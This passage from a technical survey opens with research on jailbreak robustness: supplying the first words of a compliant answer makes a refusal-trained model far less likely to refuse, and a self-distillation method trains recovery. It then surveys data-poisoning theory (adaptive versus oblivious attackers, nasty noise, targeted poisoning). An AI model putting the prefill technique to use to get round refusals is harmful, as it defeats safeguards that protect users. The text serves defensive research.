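All these methods broaden or strengthen the attacks on the prompt. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, argue that they overlook a weakness in the answer, because training on fixed refusals teaches a model how to begin a refusal but gives it little guidance once it has started to comply. When they supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, a Qwen model trained with DAT became much less likely to refuse.

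Their alternative has the model answer an attacked prompt itself. At every point in that answer, a frozen copy given only the original request, without the attack, computes probabilities for the next token, and training moves the model towards them. The model thus learns to recover after it has started to comply. On two models, fewer behaviours remained vulnerable to at least one attack than after DAT. The model trained this way also recovered more often at every length of compliant opening tested, though it still refused too many harmless requests.

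Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove that a loss on fixed answers can leave the chance of recovery completely undetermined. The proof assumes that a model's predictions at different points can vary independently, which isn't true of a real network, so the experiment is better evidence. It suggests that DAT would have fallen short even if its training had covered every harmful prompt, because the missing training examples were unfinished answers.

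## Does the distinction matter when the attacker corrupts the training data?

In poisoning, the attacker may corrupt either the actual training examples or only the distribution they come from. For most learning problems, a defender who can withstand the second, weaker attacker can also withstand the first by collecting more data, although the known guarantees require far more data than anyone has. But for some specially constructed problems, no amount of data is enough. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are also problems with a known distribution that a fast learner can solve easily when chance decides which clean examples disappear, but that no fast learner can solve when the attacker decides, even if the attacker corrupts far fewer examples.

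### What the attacker sees

An oblivious attacker decides how to corrupt the data before anyone draws the training set, while an adaptive attacker sees the training set first and then alters part of it. Suppose a company trains its spam filter on 5,000 emails and the attacker can corrupt a share $\eta = 5\%$ of the data. An adaptive attacker, such as an employee with access to the stored emails, can read all 5,000 and replace up to 250 of them. An oblivious attacker, such as a spammer who writes to addresses the company monitors, can only shift the distribution of emails, by a total variation distance of at most 5%. The company then draws its 5,000 emails from the shifted distribution.

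Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, describe both attackers with one cost function. Let $\rho(z,z')$ be the cost of changing an example $z$ into $z'$. The adaptive attacker can turn the training set $z_1,\dots,z_n$ into any $z_1',\dots,z_n'$ with

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho(z_i,z_i')\le 1,$$

and the oblivious attacker can turn the distribution $\mathcal D$ into any $\mathcal D'$ for which some transport plan $\pi$ satisfies

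$$\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\bigl[\rho(z,z')\bigr]\le 1.$$

If every change costs $1/\eta$, the adaptive attacker can change a fraction $\eta$ of the examples, and the oblivious attacker can move a fraction $\eta$ of the probability. Each attacker has a single budget for all its changes, as in a Wasserstein ball of finite order. An infinite cost again forbids a change, so a defender can limit either attacker to, for example, flipping labels or deleting examples.

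The distinction between oblivious and adaptive attackers is therefore separate from the one between sample-level and distribution-level assumptions. These assumptions differ in how finely they limit the attacker's manipulations, whereas oblivious and adaptive attackers can have the same limits and differ only in what they know when they act. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because learning theorists call the whole training set "the sample", and say that the adaptive attacker corrupts the sample while the oblivious one corrupts the distribution.

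### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Most of this theory uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, in which an unknown function from a known class labels the inputs. With high probability, the learner must find a function that rarely disagrees with the unknown one.

Under malicious noise, the attacker controls each training example independently with probability $\eta$, and can supply any input with any label. The learner's other examples are correctly labelled. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, give this attacker unlimited computing power and access to the entire history of the learner's computation. The attacker is only partly adaptive because it knows the earlier examples but not the later ones.

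*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced a stronger attacker, who sees the whole training set and chooses which examples to replace. The only restriction is that the number of replaced examples follows a binomial distribution with parameters $\eta$ and $n$, as it does under malicious noise.

Suppose 200 of the company's 5,000 emails are spam containing the word "pills". Under malicious noise with $\eta=5\%$, the attacker can replace only a random 5% or so of the emails, which includes about 10 of the 200. The attacker can add misleading emails but can't remove the other 190. Under nasty noise, the attacker chooses which emails to replace and can almost always replace all 200.

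*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang et al., 2026) separates the nasty attacker's two advantages, which are seeing the whole sample and choosing which examples to remove. The table adds three related models from the paper's proofs.

| Model | What the attacker sees | What decides which clean data disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | The distribution | Chance |
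| Total-variation noise | The distribution | The attacker |
| Malicious noise | The examples so far | Chance |
| Strong malicious noise | The whole training set | Chance |
| Nasty noise | The whole training set | The attacker |

The nasty attacker also does more damage to the best possible classifier. Bshouty and colleagues showed that no learner can guarantee an error below $2\eta$, which is 10% in this example. Under malicious noise the limit is $\eta/(1-\eta)$, or 5.3%. (Both limits apply to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. Randomised ones can do better.)

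### A defence against the adaptive attacker covers the oblivious one

An adaptive attacker can imitate an oblivious one. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, give a short proof for Huber contamination, in which the attacker picks a distribution $\mathcal A$ and the learner receives examples from

$$\mathcal D'=(1-\eta)\,\mathcal D+\eta\,\mathcal A.$$

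An attacker who holds a clean training set can independently replace each example, with probability $\eta$, by a fresh draw from $\mathcal A$. The resulting examples are independent draws from $\mathcal D'$, so a learner that withstands every attack on the training set at this rate must also withstand contamination of the distribution.

The number of corrupted examples varies with the coin flips. In a second lemma, Balcan and colleagues show that with at least $\ln(2/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ examples, the corrupted share stays below $\eta+\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For 5,000 emails and $\delta=1\%$, $\epsilon$ is 3.3 percentage points. A learner that tolerates any corruption of up to 8.3% of its emails therefore has a 99% chance of being safe from an attacker who gets to corrupt each email with probability 5%. The bound is quite loose here, since the corrupted share would exceed 5.8%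 less than 1% of the time.

### The converse needs more data

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, studied whether protection against the oblivious attacker can be turned into protection against the adaptive one. They describe the difference as the order of the quantifiers. Against an oblivious attacker, the learner must succeed on most training sets for each allowed distribution, whereas against an adaptive attacker, it must succeed under every allowed corruption of most training sets.

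A learner that withstands an oblivious attacker won't always withstand an adaptive one. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and a contrived learner fails whenever the number of spam emails in its training set is divisible by 100. This happens about 1% of the time, and an oblivious attacker can barely change that. An adaptive attacker can count the spam emails and alter at most 50 emails to make the count divisible by 100, so the learner fails every time.

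The remedy is subsampling. The company collects many more emails than it needs, say a million, and trains on 5,000 chosen at random. The attacker can still control the number of spam emails in the million, but not in the 5,000. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that subsampling works against attackers who add examples, and Blanc and Valiant extended this to every cost function. The learner still trains on $n$ examples, so training itself takes no longer, but the company must collect

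$$m=O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln v)^2}{\epsilon^4}\right)$$

examples, where $v$ is the number of versions into which the attacker can turn any one example, including leaving it unchanged. The probability of any outcome, such as an error above 10%, then differs by at most $\epsilon$ between the worst adaptive and the worst oblivious attack.

With $n=100$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and an attacker who can only flip labels ($v=2$), the formula gives about 480 billion examples if the unstated constant is 1. The theorem shows that the extra data grow only polynomially, but the numbers it gives are too large to help decide how many emails to collect.

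The formula also connects the two distinctions. If the emails have 500 yes-or-no features and the attacker can replace an email and its label with anything, $v$ is $2^{501}$ and the required $m$ is about 250,000 times as large as for label flips. Detailed limits on the attacker therefore reduce the data needed for the guarantee when the attacker corrupts the training data, although they often made training slower under evasion.

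To see how the proof works, suppose the training set consists of fair coin flips and the attacker can change half of them. After looking at the flips, the attacker makes them all heads or all tails, whichever is already more common. Two flips chosen at random then always agree, and half the time they are both heads. No single oblivious attack can produce this pattern, because independent draws that come up heads half the time would often disagree. But an oblivious attacker who first chooses at random between "all heads" and "all tails" reproduces the pattern exactly.

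Blanc and Valiant prove that something similar is always possible. After subsampling, any adaptive attack is close to a random choice among oblivious attacks. At least one of those attacks does as much damage as their average, so a learner that withstands all of them also withstands the adaptive attack, up to the small error $\epsilon$. The main step in the proof is to fix the values of a few examples, which makes small groups of the others nearly independent. Because few values are fixed, the remaining examples also follow a distribution close to one that an oblivious attacker could have produced.

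For some problems, a defender needs more data against an adaptive attacker than against an oblivious one. Suppose a defender wants to estimate the number of machines in a botnet from 5,000 log entries, and each machine is equally likely to appear in an entry. About 12 pairs of entries would share a machine if there were a million machines, and about 50 pairs would if there were 250,000. An adaptive attacker who can delete 5% of the entries can remove one from each pair, so that no machine appears twice in either case and the defender can't tell the two apart. An oblivious attacker can only keep some machines out of the log in advance, which hardly changes the number of pairs. For problems of this kind, Blanc and Valiant show that the adaptive attacker raises the number of examples needed from about $\sqrt N$ to about $N$, where $N$ is the largest possible number of machines.

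### Learners that only use averages

Many learners need no subsampling. A statistical query algorithm never looks at individual examples. It asks for averages, such as the share of emails that are spam and contain "pills", and receives each answer to within a tolerance $\tau$. For these algorithms, Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that the adaptive attacker is essentially no stronger than the oblivious one. With $q$ queries and a failure probability of $\delta$, the number of examples grows as

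$$\frac{q\ln(1/\tau)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\tau^2},$$

which is also how it grows when nobody corrupts the data. Against attackers who add or replace examples, only the constant can change.

The proof first considers a single average and, for each clean training set, the highest value to which an adaptive attacker could raise it. Changing one clean example changes this value very little, so for nearly all training sets the value is close to its mean. That mean can't exceed what an oblivious attacker could achieve, because averaging the adaptive attacker's results over all training sets gives a shifted distribution that is within the budget. To handle several queries, the proof combines them into one weighted average that would reveal any set of answers no oblivious attacker could cause.

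Every algorithm that Blanc, Lange and colleagues knew at the time to withstand adversarial noise could be written in this form. For a defender using one of them, assuming an adaptive attacker therefore adds almost nothing to what training requires.

### When computing time is limited

Nasty noise differs from malicious noise in more than what the attacker sees, so the equivalence between adaptive and oblivious attackers doesn't settle how the two kinds of noise compare. With unlimited computing time, the difference hardly matters. The learner can try every function in the class and keep the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels, which gives an error proportional to $\eta$ under either kind of noise. This search usually takes far too long, so Blanc, Huang and colleagues compare the noise rates that learners can tolerate in polynomial time.

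Their first result concerns learners that work for every distribution of inputs. If such a learner achieves an error of $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise at rate $\eta$, they can convert it into one that achieves

$$1.01\,\bigl(\varepsilon(1-\eta)+\eta\bigr)$$

under nasty noise at the same rate, still in polynomial time. The probability of failure rises by at most 1%, for example from 5% to 5.05%. For $\eta=5\%$ and the best possible malicious-noise error of 5.3%, the formula gives 10.1%, almost exactly the 10% limit for nasty noise. The defender doesn't have to settle for a lower noise rate, but the guaranteed error nearly doubles.

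The proof first deals with the attacker's ability to choose what disappears. Suppose an oblivious attacker removes the spam containing "pills" from the distribution and replaces it with something else. To the learner, the remaining clean emails look like ordinary data from a distribution without such spam. A learner that works for every distribution also works for that one, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. On the original distribution, it may misclassify all the removed emails, but they make up at most a fraction $\eta$ of the total, which explains the $+\eta$ in the formula. Subsampling then extends the protection from this oblivious attacker to the nasty one.

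Subsampling alone would make the required data grow too fast as the allowed failure probability $\delta$ shrinks. Without noise, the usual way to make failure less likely is to train several classifiers on separate parts of the data and pick the one that does best on a held-out part. This can fail under nasty noise, because the attacker sees all the parts and can coordinate the corruption across them. Blanc, Huang and colleagues instead produce many classifiers whose average error is reliably low, using an amount of data that grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$.

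### When the distribution is known in advance

The second result, by contrast, shows that the distinction can matter for learners that only have to work for one known distribution, such as the uniform one. This result assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this assumption, for any number $r$, however large, there is a class of functions that a fast learner can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate $\eta$, but that no fast learner can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate $\eta/r$.

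The construction hides a secret key in the data. The labels of some inputs are the bits of a codeword from which the learner can work out the key, and each bit appears in many examples. The labels of all other inputs come from a pseudorandom function and look random to anyone without the key. An accurate learner therefore has to recover the codeword.

A malicious attacker can't remove all the clean copies of a bit. The most effective attack is to add copies with the opposite label, but the learner can see from the contradiction that the bit is in doubt. Even when many bits are in doubt, the learner can use the code to narrow the possibilities to a short list of codewords, then test each candidate on the remaining data.

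A nasty attacker can change a bit without leaving a contradiction. Blanc, Huang and colleagues use only codewords with very few ones. If 2% of the bits are ones, the attacker changes them to zeros, and the learner sees only zeros whatever the key is. Making the ones rarer widens the gap between the two noise rates.

In the first result, the learner could handle missing data because it worked for every distribution. Here it only has to work for one distribution, and the nasty attacker exploits this by removing exactly the informative examples.

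The gap is much smaller for learners that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input once with each label never changes their output. Against such a learner, a malicious attacker can cancel a clean example by adding the same input with the opposite label, then add a false example, which takes two corruptions where a nasty attacker needs one. Any fast learner of this type that tolerates malicious noise at 10% can therefore be used to build a fast learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 5%. Under the same cryptographic assumption, this factor of two cannot be improved in general.

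The classes with a large gap are artificial, and nobody has shown that a natural class has one. For a defender with a practical learning problem, the factor of two is probably a better guide than the arbitrarily large gap.

### Learning the distribution itself

The type of attacker can also determine whether learning is possible, even with unlimited computing time. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) studies learners that estimate a whole distribution instead of classifying inputs. Such a learner is robust if, with enough data, its error in total variation distance gets arbitrarily close to a fixed multiple of the attacker's budget.

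Earlier work had shown that if a class of distributions is learnable from clean data, it is also robustly learnable when an oblivious attacker adds false data. Lechner and colleagues found a class for which this fails when the attacker is adaptive. Each distribution in it puts most of its probability on one uninformative point, spreads a small share evenly over a finite set of numbers, and puts a much smaller share on an indicator that identifies the set. Without an attacker, the learner draws samples until it sees an indicator.

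Suppose the true set contains a billion numbers and 100 of them appear in the training data. An adaptive attacker makes up a set of a million numbers that includes those 100, and adds indicators for it. The learner now has indicators for two sets that both fit the data. If the smaller set is the true one, the attacker adds indicators for a larger set that contains it, and the learner faces the same choice. An oblivious attacker would have to choose the smaller set before the 100 numbers were drawn, and nearly all of those numbers would then fall outside it.

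More data don't help, because the class always contains sets large enough for the same argument to apply. This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, in whose formula the number of examples needed grows with the number of possible changes and has no finite value when that number is infinite. Lechner and colleagues call the problem somewhat contrived. Data on a computer have finite precision, so in practice the gap would be very large rather than infinite.

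### If the attacker knows the test input

What the attacker knows about the input to be classified can matter more than what they know about the training set. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees both before corrupting a share $\eta$ of the training set. Such an attacker might be a company that wants one particular advertisement to pass a filter.

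Let $D$ be the VC dimension of the class. If some function in the class labels everything correctly, the best error a learner can guarantee is proportional to $D\eta$. For linear classifiers with 500 features, $D$ is 501. With a proportionality constant of 1, corrupting one example in 2,000 ($\eta = 0.0005$) could cause an error of about 25%, compared with the limit of 0.1% for nasty noise without a target. If no function in the class labels everything correctly, Chornomaz and colleagues show that the unavoidable additional error is about $\sqrt{D\eta}$, or 50% in this example.

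Their lower bound considers a learner that predicts the next toss of a biased coin from past tosses. With $\eta=1\%$, a good learner must nearly always predict tails when the probability of heads is 40%, and heads when it is 60%. Somewhere between these values, raising the probability of heads by two percentage points must therefore raise the learner's chance of predicting heads by roughly 0.1. An attacker who knows the coming toss can set the coin's probability near that point, then shift it by one percentage point in whichever direction misleads the learner. Up to logarithmic factors, this attacker does as much damage without looking at the training set as any attacker who does look at it.

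Balcan and colleagues respond to targeted attacks by attaching a guarantee to each prediction. Their learner outputs a label and a level $\eta$, and the label is correct as long as the attacker has corrupted at most a share $\eta$ of the training set. To find the level, the learner collects all functions in the class that disagree with at most a share $\eta$ of the training labels. Under that limit on corruption, the true function must be among them, so if they all agree on the new input, that answer is correct.

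This moves much of the computation from training to use. For each incoming email, the company would have to train twice, once with many copies of that email labelled as spam and once with the copies labelled as legitimate. If each training run takes a minute, 10,000 emails would take about two weeks of computing.

Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for linear classifiers on data from certain well-behaved distributions, but only for an attacker who corrupts examples picked at random. The proof relies on the remaining clean examples being a random sample, which they no longer are when the attacker chooses which examples to replace.
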